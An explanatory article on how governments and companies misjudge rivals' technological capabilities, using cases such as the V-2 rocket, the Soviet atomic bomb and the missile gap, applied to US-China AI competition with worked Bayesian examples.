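# Misjudging a rival's AI capabilities: real progress dismissed, exaggerated claims believed

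## How a rival's capability is estimated

Governments and companies that compete over a technology usually have to judge their rivals' progress from outside. A rival may publish some of its work and hide the rest, and it may want to look stronger or weaker than it is. Intelligence services faced this problem with rockets, atomic bombs and missiles in the mid-twentieth century. In the 2020s, the United States and China face it with artificial intelligence (AI), as do the few companies that build the strongest systems.

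An underestimate puts a rival's capability too low or its arrival too late, and an overestimate does the opposite. Often there is a specific claim to judge, such as an announced weapon or a published test score. The claim may be true or false, and it may be believed or dismissed, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Observers believe it | Observers dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Correct estimate | Underestimate |
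| The claim is exaggerated | Overestimate | Correct estimate |

Hype is any exaggerated claim, whether or not the claimant believes it. A bluff is hype in which the claimant knows it lacks the capability it claims. Looking for signs of lying won't expose hype that the claimant sincerely believes.

Langan Riekhof and Lin's *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, gives examples of three of the four outcomes. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had expected. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had kept up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found no evidence of them after the invasion. Iraq had denied having the weapons, so the exaggerated claim came from Washington rather than from the rival. Physicists examined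 and rejected the exaggerated claim of cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion under ordinary conditions.

A true claim that people believe attracts much less attention than a misjudged one. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government, because it is hard to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often estimators go wrong, though they are a better guide to how estimators go wrong.

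People also use "intelligence failure" for events that have little in common. A wrong estimate of a rival can last for years if nothing reveals the facts. A probability estimate is hard to prove wrong from one case, because an analyst who gave a 20% chance to something that then happened may have judged well.

A surprise depends on what the people in charge expected. Langan Riekhof and Lin call a technological surprise strategic when it catches key decision makers unprepared, upsets the assumptions behind their plans and requires a major response. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was such a surprise for the United States in 1957. Nobody thought satellites were impossible, but Americans were shocked that a country they regarded as backward had launched one first.

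Leaders also sometimes fail to act on sound warnings, a problem that more spying would not solve. Governments received numerous warnings of a global pandemic before COVID-19, but their attention was on other things. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) blamed major failures more on the psychology of leaders than on analysts' failure to detect the relevant data, writing that "authorities often hear but dismiss correct estimates".

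### Signal, noise and expectation

Much of the theory grew out of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) explains the surprise by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are evidence that bears on the truth, in this case on the coming attack, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. American officials had signals, but they also had a great deal of noise, and before the attack nothing distinguished the two. Telling them apart looks easy once the outcome is known, so histories of surprise often make intelligent people look foolish.

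Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, thought "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few familiar dangers, was a greater danger than unskilled reading of signals. His broad view of surprise included procrastination and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he also included people's inability to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late.

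Expectations strongly affect which information people treat as signal and which they dismiss as noise. The first hypothesis in Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) is that decision makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold. This tendency is stronger when the data are more ambiguous and when the person is more confident in the theory. Jervis drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested how well people recognised playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People found the trick cards harder to recognise and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first.

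Jervis thought it unwise for an estimator to revise a well-supported theory whenever a report conflicts with it, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory and no theory fits every fact. "Too little rigidity can be as bad as too much," he wrote. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had moved relative to its neighbours. He thought this unreasonable, crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other, and so missed the planet Neptune. Jervis was reluctant to condemn even Lalande, because scientists who pursued every discrepancy would make no progress.

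In Jervis's political example, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each fitted ambiguous German acts to a view he already held. Churchill was right about Nazi Germany and Chamberlain was wrong, so being right is weak evidence of having reasoned well. Jervis still thought that scholars and decision makers err more often by clinging to an established view than by dropping it too readily.

He was writing about intentions, which can't be observed directly. Capabilities leave more physical evidence, so analysts' expectations should have less influence on estimates of them. But the evidence for software capabilities is usually ambiguous, so expectations can still strongly influence those estimates.

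Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published for its analysts, uses an experiment to explain why early impressions last. Researchers projected blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with a blurrier picture, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a sharper picture before they could name the object. Heuer suggested that, if this result generalises beyond the laboratory, an analyst who follows a problem from the start, when the evidence is unclear, may be worse placed to judge it than a policymaker who first looks at it later.

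Abraham Ben-Zvi's comparison of five real failures to foresee a surprise attack points the same way. Heuer describes it in *Keeping an Open Mind*, another chapter of the book. Ben-Zvi separated strategic assumptions, such as Israel's belief in 1973 that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power, from tactical indicators, which are specific reports of preparations. Wherever the two conflicted, the assumption prevailed. Ben-Zvi concluded that indicators deserve more weight. They may, but the study covered only failures, so it excluded any case in which a sound assumption overrode a false alarm.

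### What the estimator fills in

When evidence is missing, people often assume that the other side will act as they would in its place, which Heuer calls mirror-imaging. In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of an apparent South African nuclear test site. Many officials, especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss it because they thought the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, the assumption was that fear of American economic sanctions would deter the new government from testing.

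Both of these errors concern what a rival wants, but the same habit also affects judgements of what a rival can do. An engineer with ample money and equipment, asked whether a poorer competitor could reach the same result, is likely to imagine the competitor using the engineer's own method and running out of resources. The engineer does not think of a different method because he or she never needed one.

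Analysts also tend to overlook gaps in their evidence. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches, the last of them for "all other problems", and the mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each. A second group saw the diagram with three branches removed. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen by the full share of the missing branches, but it rose by only half that much, and non-mechanics did much worse. Judging a foreign weapons programme is far harder than this task. An analyst with a list of a rival's known projects is in the same position as the second group, with no complete list to check it against.

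### Why the rival does not simply disclose

None of this explains why the rival doesn't correct the misjudgement, when it often could. Fearon (1995) posed this question about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20). Any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. But suppose each is certain it would win. Fighting then looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both $80.

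Fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war, so on a strict definition of rationality, neither emotion nor the complexity of warfare can explain why both sides expect to win. The remaining explanation is that each state knows things about its own forces that the other does not. But rational leaders would also realise that the other side has secrets, and both would gain by sharing what they know, since an agreed estimate would reveal bargains that both prefer to a fight. Fearon therefore concludes that lack of information cannot be the whole cause of war. The cause must also include each side's incentive to misrepresent its strength, which prevents disclosure. A weak state can get better terms by passing for strong, and a strong one may prefer to hide an advantage until it can use it.

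A rival's announcement of strength reveals little if weak and strong rivals would both make it. An act that is hard to perform without the capability, known as a costly signal, is better evidence. But observers' expectations can lead them to misread even a costly signal. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer concluded from research on military deception that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes, so a bluff works best on a rival who half expects it.

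AI developers have incentives both to exaggerate and to conceal their capabilities. A company that needs investors or customers gains from exaggeration. A Chinese company may have reason to be vague about its hardware because of export controls, which in this rivalry are mainly American legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the competition between the United States and China, says that neither the governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. The true position therefore seldom becomes clear until some event reveals it. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the same rivalry, but gives more weight to his other explanation for war, the difficulty of making promises a rival can trust.

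### The evidence about a rival's AI

Observers usually want to know whether a rival has a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, or how many months behind the rival's best model is. They have six main kinds of evidence.

Chips are the most tangible evidence of a rival's capability. Developers train large models on many specialised chips, so a count of a company's chips gives a rough idea of what it can attempt. The count may miss chips that the company smuggled in or rented abroad, and it does not measure how well the company's engineers use the chips they have, which is harder to discover. JPMorganChase notes that hardware comparisons, in which the United States has a clear lead, did not capture how close Chinese models had come to American ones by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. The bank attributes that misreading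 to an assumption, common in some American circles, that China can imitate but not innovate.

Staff and scientific papers are evidence of a rival's skill and direction. Hiring shows which work a company is prioritizing, but a strong team can still be stuck. A paper shows that its authors knew a method by a certain date, but they choose what to publish, and a company with a valuable result has a reason to keep it secret. Public claims can also make a rival look more capable than it is. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that many supposed breakthroughs, as the media and research institutions first present them, are hype that does not survive independent testing.

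Another way to estimate a rival's capability is to look at its models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, used to compare models. Scores are precise and easy to quote, but the developer has often measured them itself. If the questions were in the training data, a model can do well from something close to memory. A held-out benchmark, which the testers keep from developers, reduces that risk. Even a reliable score covers only the tasks in the set, and converting a difference between two scores into a lead in months requires further statistical assumptions.

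Released models are better evidence than any of these, because outsiders can try them on tasks of their own choosing. Some developers offer access only through an online service and can change the model behind it without notice. Others publish an open-weight model, whose weights (the trained numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and test. This is about as credible a signal as a software company can send, since testing would soon expose a weak model. But a release shows only the developer's minimum capability, because it may have a better model that it hasn't released. The weights also don't show what the training cost or which chips it used. They don't settle how much the developer relied on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which affects whether it could have reached that capability alone.

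Espionage could in principle supply what all the other evidence lacks, such as the internal test results of a model that nobody outside the company has seen. It is also the hardest evidence to check, because the source may be a plant, or an employee who sincerely believes the company's publicity. Intelligence reports usually carry a caveat about doubtful sources, but Heuer suspected that the caveat makes no difference to how much readers believe a report that contains a plausible new connection.

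### Weighing it: an example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the logically consistent way to combine a prior belief with new evidence. Its simplest form multiplies the odds that a claim was true before the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the new odds.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an observer sees a 20% probability that a developer has a model equal to the world's best, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The developer then announces that it has such a model. Developers that have one tend to announce it, but so do many that don't, so assume the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely from a developer that has one. The odds become 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the probability rises to 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

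Next the developer releases the weights, and the model performs as claimed when outsiders test it. If this result is 50 times as likely from a developer with the capability as from one without it, the odds rise from 0.375 to 18.75, and the probability from 27% to about 95%. The probability stays below 100% because tests can mislead.

A stubborn observer can use the same arithmetic honestly. Someone who began at 2% would reach only 3% after the announcement and about 60% after the release. This illustrates Jervis's defence of rigidity, that two people can treat the evidence identically and still disagree a good deal. The reasoning goes wrong when an observer's expectation also determines how strongly they weigh the evidence. An observer who decides in advance that any impressive model from this developer must be a copy reduces the factor of 50 to nearly 1, and after that no release will change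 the estimate much.

Several of the biases Heuer describes are mistakes in this calculation. He found that people are oversensitive to consistency and treat many agreeing reports as strong evidence, even when all of them go back to one source. If five newspapers repeat the announcement and the observer multiplies by 1.5 for each, the estimate rises from 20% to about 65%, even though all five reports come from a single press release. People also tend to accept or reject a doubtful report completely when they should discount it. In Heuer's example, a report is 75% likely to be true and, if true, makes some event 75% likely. He multiplies the two and puts the event at 56%, which is strictly the chance that the report is true and the event happens. The event could also happen if the report is false, so its full probability is somewhat higher, but his point about overconfidence still holds.

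The absence of a release is also evidence. Suppose a developer with the capability would have released its weights by now half the time, and one without it 1% of the time, which is the same ratio of 50. If no weights have appeared, the observer should multiply the odds by 0.5 / 0.99, which lowers the probability from 27% to about 16%. If the company never releases weights, their absence is almost no evidence either way. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled Pearl Harbor in a similar way and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted.

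### When to act, and why failures persist

A probability does not settle what to do. That depends on what each mistake would cost, compared with having chosen correctly. Let p be the probability that the rival's claim is real. An observer who acts on a false claim pays C(false alarm), and this happens with probability 1 − p. An observer who does nothing about a true claim pays C(miss), with probability p. Acting is the cheaper course when

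(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The observer in the example started at 20%. The announcement was weak evidence, but it raised the estimate to 27%, which made action worthwhile even though the claim was still far more likely to be exaggerated than true. If the claim did prove exaggerated, critics would call the response an overreaction, but they would be wrong given this ratio of harms. If a false alarm instead did four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold would be 80%, and only the tested weights would raise the estimate above it. Blum and Paté-Cornell similarly say that such reasoning would have been useful to the people in charge in 1941, when the probabilities of the different attacks were fairly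 low but the consequences were grave.

Counting errors is a bad way to grade an estimator because some errors matter much more than others. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he told them they were wrong. He reportedly said that he had been mistaken only twice, but those two mistakes were about the world wars.

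The formula is crude because it assumes one decision, two options and fixed consequences. A real government can start with a small step, such as testing the rival's model, and a real rival reacts. But the formula shows the difficulty at the centre of Betts's argument. With the same evidence, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Only better evidence, or better interpretation of it, reduces both. Betts did not think reorganisation could improve either much, because the evidence is inherently ambiguous and institutional reforms decay.

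Betts reviewed the usual remedies and found that each was either impractical, given how little time leaders have, or had drawbacks as well as benefits. Worst-case analysis reduces the risk of missing a real threat but increases the risk of a false alarm. Multiple advocacy gives rival views a fair hearing before the leader. Betts noted that if it succeeds in giving those views equal weight, it strengthens mistaken arguments along with accurate ones, and leaves a leader who is not an expert to choose between experts who disagree.

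False alarms can also make people less likely to believe the next warning. In May 1973, the Israeli command considered an Arab attack more likely than it would in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had been challenging, and by October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues. Analysts can also look incompetent when their warning leads the attacker to call off the attack, because their prediction then turns out false.

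Whole governments can overcorrect in this way. Around 1960, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) reviewed the forecasts that American defence secretaries gave Congress in the years that followed. He found that they had underestimated the future size of the Soviet offensive force, even as a theory took hold that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces.

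## The V-2 rocket and the Soviet atomic bomb

The British government spent much of 1943 arguing about whether Germany was building a long-range rocket. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, almost four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. The British and American governments have since released many of the secret papers, so historians can compare what the estimators knew with what Germany and the Soviet Union were doing.

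### The reports from Peenemünde

The German army's A-4 rocket, better known as the V-2, was the first long-range ballistic missile. It was about 46 feet long and weighed nearly 13 tons fueled. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen and carried a warhead of just under a ton about 200 miles. Engineers under Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer, developed it at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, where it first flew successfully on 3 October 1942.

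Britain received a warning about Peenemünde in November 1939, when an anonymous writer sent its naval attaché in Oslo a long account of new German weapons. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, reports that some officials suspected a hoax because they doubted that one man could know so much. Much of the account later proved accurate. But the intelligence services had more urgent problems, and they learned almost nothing more about rockets for three years.

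In December 1942 agents began to report rocket trials on the Baltic. *The Mare's Nest by David Irving* (Walker, 1967), a book review for the CIA's journal, dates serious British interest to March 1943, when hidden microphones picked up one captured German general mentioning the rocket to another. War Office intelligence officers thought the danger so grave that they told the military chiefs. In April a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, took charge of an investigation.

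R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, had the same reports and told only a few senior officers. In his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, he complained that the War Office had caused "unending trouble by barking too soon", before anyone knew enough to choose countermeasures. The official history treats both the War Office's early warning and Jones's decision to wait as legitimate. The early warning did lead people to guess at the rocket's size, and most guesses were bad.

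| Date | Estimator | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | about 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | about 12 tons | about 1 ton |
| Actual rocket | | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

The War Office came close by luck. Its paper described a rocket 95 feet long, and its figures were apparently based on an unstated assumption that the fuel was solid.

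### The wrong fuel

In June 1943 reconnaissance aircraft photographed rockets at Peenemünde. The photographs gave British experts a rough size, but to work out the weight they also needed to know the fuel. Jones explains in *The Scientific Intelligencer* that they based their estimate on the only practicable rockets they knew, which burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a steel case. The whole case had to withstand the pressure of the exhaust gases, so cordite could make up at most half the rocket's weight. On that basis a rocket about 45 feet long and 6 feet across would weigh about 80 tons.

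A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A cylinder of that size has a volume of about 36 cubic metres. Steel weighs about 7.8 tonnes per cubic metre and cordite about 1.6, so if the rocket contains m tonnes of each,

m / 7.8 + m / 1.6 = 36

and m is about 48, which makes 96 tonnes for a full cylinder and somewhat less for one with a pointed nose. Nobody would build so heavy a missile to deliver a small charge, so the experts also gave it a warhead of about 10 tons.

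Their arithmetic was sound, but the A-4 pumped its liquid propellants into a combustion chamber, so only the chamber had to withstand the full pressure and the tanks could be light. About nine of the rocket's 13 tons were alcohol and oxygen.

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, took the huge weight as a reason to doubt the whole story. At a meeting of the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943, he argued that the Germans were unlikely to devote themselves to such an unwieldy weapon, which was also hard to reconcile with what British experts thought possible. The rocket would apparently need an enormous launcher, and no one had definitely found one. He suspected an elaborate cover for something else, possibly a flying bomb, partly because the Germans had left the rockets in the open without camouflage. The same mistake about fuel led some officials to overestimate the weapon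 and others to doubt that it existed.

Walker blames Cherwell's scepticism on jealousy of Sandys. Jealousy may have strengthened it, but others shared his technical doubts. Cherwell was also right that the Germans had a flying bomb, the V-1. They were testing it at Peenemünde too, and it reached London before the V-2.

Sandys and Jones argued against the hoax theory on different grounds. If the rockets were decoys, a successful hoax would lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, which the Germans would want only if the site was unimportant. But Jones had a circular about petrol coupons from a clerk in the German Air Ministry. It listed the experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, with Peenemünde above several that he knew to be important. The clerk had no reason to think the British would read it, so it was much better evidence than anything the Germans had left where it could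 be photographed.

Jones was right that the rocket existed, but at that stage he knew no more about its weight than the experts did. His section's report of 26 June, excerpted in the National Archives' *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943), put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. In later accounts he contrasted the experts' figure of 80 tons with his own of 12, which he did not reach until August 1944.

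The committee decided to bomb Peenemünde. Officials had calculated that a 10-ton warhead landing on London every hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people. That risk justified the raid even to a minister who thought Cherwell was probably right. Nearly 600 bombers attacked on the night of 17 August 1943, and 40 did not return.

### How the British found the right answer

A fuel expert, I. Lubbock of the Asiatic Petroleum Company, visited the United States that summer and saw experiments that used liquid fuels to help aircraft take off. He also learned about using a pump to force the liquids into a rocket's combustion chamber, instead of the heavy bottles of compressed air that British designers had pictured. Within days of returning, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket of the size in the photographs. Ten of eleven British experts then agreed that such a rocket could carry between one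 and five tons for 200 miles.

Much of this information was publicly available. The American inventor Robert Goddard had launched a rocket fuelled by petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926 and published a paper on liquid propellants in 1936, but British engineers had paid little attention to liquid-fuel rockets. German experts had nearly made the same mistake. In January 1932 the head of the army's ballistics section reported that black powder was still the only practical propellant, but Dornberger persuaded him to let the liquid-fuel work continue.

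Scientists who fail at something, or never try it, are tempted to suppose that a law of nature forbids it. Jones called such supposed laws "principles of impotence". When scientists judge a rival, this temptation leads to a technical form of mirror-imaging, in which they assume that the rival shares their own limits.

Lubbock's news showed that a large rocket could fly, but it did not correct the estimate of the rocket's weight. In October 1943 Cherwell still expected the rocket to turn out to be "a mare's nest", and still pictured a 60-ton machine. Most experts who believed in the rocket thought the Germans would fire it from a giant mortar, and analysts wasted much effort looking for one.

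On 13 June 1944 a test rocket from Peenemünde came down in Sweden, and British officers who examined the wreck noticed a pump that seemed to use the fuel as a lubricant. This reminded Jones of a textbook method for liquefying gases and convinced him that the rocket used liquid oxygen. He had hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners, many of them bogus, and until then he had no way to tell which ones to trust. He now picked out those that mentioned liquid oxygen. There were only five, and all of them gave the rocket a low weight.

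The government underestimated the threat once more. As Allied armies advanced quickly through France and Belgium, the deputies to the military chiefs concluded on 6 September 1944 that London no longer needed to expect rockets. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, records that an intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters objected at once, because the rocket could reach London from western Holland. Two days later, a rocket fired from near The Hague killed three people in Chiswick.

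V-2s eventually killed 2,754 people in Britain. Jones thought the Peenemünde raid had delayed the attacks by several months. The raid probably helped, but the rocket was also unreliable. By mid-March 1944, the Germans had tried to launch 57 V-2s at their new test range in Poland, and only four had reached the target area.

Walker notes that even late in the affair the British found it hard to believe that Germany would build such an expensive rocket to deliver a ton of explosive inaccurately. They were right that it was a poor use of German resources, but that was little evidence of whether Germany would build it. After the war Britain pursued the technology itself. Hall (2019), in *The Other End of a Trajectory*, describes a widespread view in Britain that German work on the rocket might save years of development.

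### The American estimates of the Soviet bomb

American analysts correctly believed that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they were wrong about when it would succeed. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates produced most of the estimates, and from 1949 a joint committee of several agencies also produced some. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and a collection of the declassified papers edited by Burr (2009) trace how the predicted dates changed.

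| Date of estimate | Earliest possible | Most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | no date given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. British intelligence had been slightly closer, forecasting January 1951.

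Analysts predicted late dates mainly because they expected the Soviet Union to be short of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on the richest ore, and with Britain it had taken control of most sources abroad. Soviet ore sometimes contained only 1 or 2% uranium, and prewar surveys suggested there was little of it. Analysts also expected Western export restrictions to keep Soviet laboratories short of equipment. By 1946, however, Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals, and the analysts had no direct evidence of these deposits.

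The analysts based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to reach their first test in July 1945, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The bomb came only four months before that date, 32 months after the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946. American experience was a good guide to the Soviet pace, although Steury faults the analysts for relying on it. Their mistake was to treat that pace as the worst case and put the likely date years later.

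They also gave no weight to espionage. Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and Burr estimates that their information saved the Soviet project a year or two. As late as July 1950, months after the arrest of the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs, the CIA still estimated that the project had not benefited from espionage. Jones pointed out that Soviet scientists also knew after Hiroshima that a bomb could work, so they could discard any experiment that suggested otherwise.

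### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts did have one excellent source, reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 these showed that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists could use calcium that pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other use could account for so much. Wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures. In July a source supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. The quantities implied that the Soviet Union might be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

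In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive material of the bomb. They then set this conclusion aside because they estimated that Soviet uranium reserves were too small for such a big project. As in the cases Ben-Zvi studied, they trusted their assumption over the specific report.

Their uranium argument had a weakness even if the reserves were small, because a shortage of ore limits how many bombs a country can build much more than it delays the first one. In 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* told President Harry Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised the forecast of the number of Soviet bombs in 1955 but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

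### The detection of the test

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. Technicians checked the filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

The Air Force sent up more aircraft to collect samples, and British aircraft found traces north of Scotland. The US Navy found debris in rainwater at stations in Alaska and Washington. Tracerlab, a private contractor, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed the debris separately. The products of nuclear fission decay at different known rates, so their proportions show roughly when they formed. Los Alamos put their age at a month or less. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. The agreement between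 these groups was strong evidence because they used different measurements. The Air Force also concluded that the bomb had used plutonium.

On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a report that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Yet in a paper issued on 20 September, 22 days after the test, Hillenkoetter's analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. In a letter dated the same day, the scientist Vannevar Bush and other experts supported the Air Force's finding. Burr attributes the lapse to the analysts' limited involvement in scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also explain it, because few people in Washington knew what the detection office did.

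Truman announced on 23 September that there was evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union, but did not call it a bomb. RallyPoint's *Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* says that he had at first refused to believe the finding and ordered a recheck, though the account is unreliable, since it wrongly describes the test as underground. In January 1953, just after leaving office, Truman told a reporter he was still not convinced the Soviets had a working bomb.

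Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". This was roughly true of the estimate's earliest possible date, which was ten months too late. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, which was nearly four years too late.

### Complacency or thin evidence

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the problem, blamed hubris for the neglect of the Bitterfeld reports. Steury adds that the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Chester Holifield, a congressman on the committee, defended the CIA, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. He had a point, because the Soviet secret police ran the nuclear sites, and by March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving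 the country.

Better evidence did not always help either. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate mentions definite proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water, one of the two materials that could make a plutonium reactor work. The agencies had heard no rumours, even unreliable ones, about the other material, very pure graphite. If the Soviets were using only heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But the lack of rumours was weak evidence in such a secretive country, and the note warned against ruling out graphite. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did come from a graphite reactor.

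So no analyst could have worked out the month of the test. But the evidence was thin enough to call for a wide range of dates, and the analysts narrowed theirs. In December 1947 they wrote that they could not estimate a probable date. Seven months later they gave Truman a probable date of mid-1953, though they wrote in the same memo that no new information required a change in their argument. They had learned that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the project's progress in the summer of 1947, but that hardly justified settling on mid-1953 rather than just expecting delay. It seems fairer to call the analysts overconfident than complacent, and the handling of Bitterfeld supports this.

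The government as a whole was even less complacent. Lewis Strauss, an official in charge of atomic energy, feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor" and pressed for a way to detect foreign tests. The Army gave its air force the job in September 1947, and a basic network was running by the spring of 1949, a year before the earliest date then estimated for a Soviet bomb. Strauss and his allies had in effect prepared for the estimate being wrong.

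### What the surprise led to

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Leading scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme, but the Soviet test had greatly strengthened the case for one. Truman also ordered the policy review that became NSC 68, an April 1950 report calling for massive military spending. Washington would probably have had to make these choices even if the CIA had predicted the Soviet bomb to the month. But with an accurate estimate, it could have debated them before the test, rather than deciding on the hydrogen bomb in the four months after Truman announced that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

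Soviet leaders had kept their project secret partly to avoid prompting the United States to speed up its own, and they did not know that the United States could detect a test. After Truman announced the test, they tried to give the impression that they had possessed the bomb since 1947. Burr also writes that the test made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of South Korea.

American estimates soon overstated Soviet capabilities instead. In early October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

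## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik. Soviet engineers had succeeded earlier than expected, as they had with their first atomic test eight years before, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs. Official estimates at first allowed for as many as 500 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, but the Soviet Union had four launchers at that time.

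### What Sputnik proved

The main American forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services tried to agree on a judgement. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote. Before the launches, the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that they moved the date after the launches to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

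Some change was reasonable, because a satellite launch is hard to fake. The second Sputnik reportedly weighed 1,120 pounds. *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special CIA estimate of December 1957, calculated that a two-stage rocket able to launch it could probably carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles. It also noted that a satellite launch tolerates larger guidance errors than a missile attack does. The evidence was thin, since analysts had detected only four launches from the new test range, two of which carried the satellites. The deputy director for intelligence at the Joint Staff thought the other two were mainly trials for the satellites, and that the missile's own flight tests had not begun.

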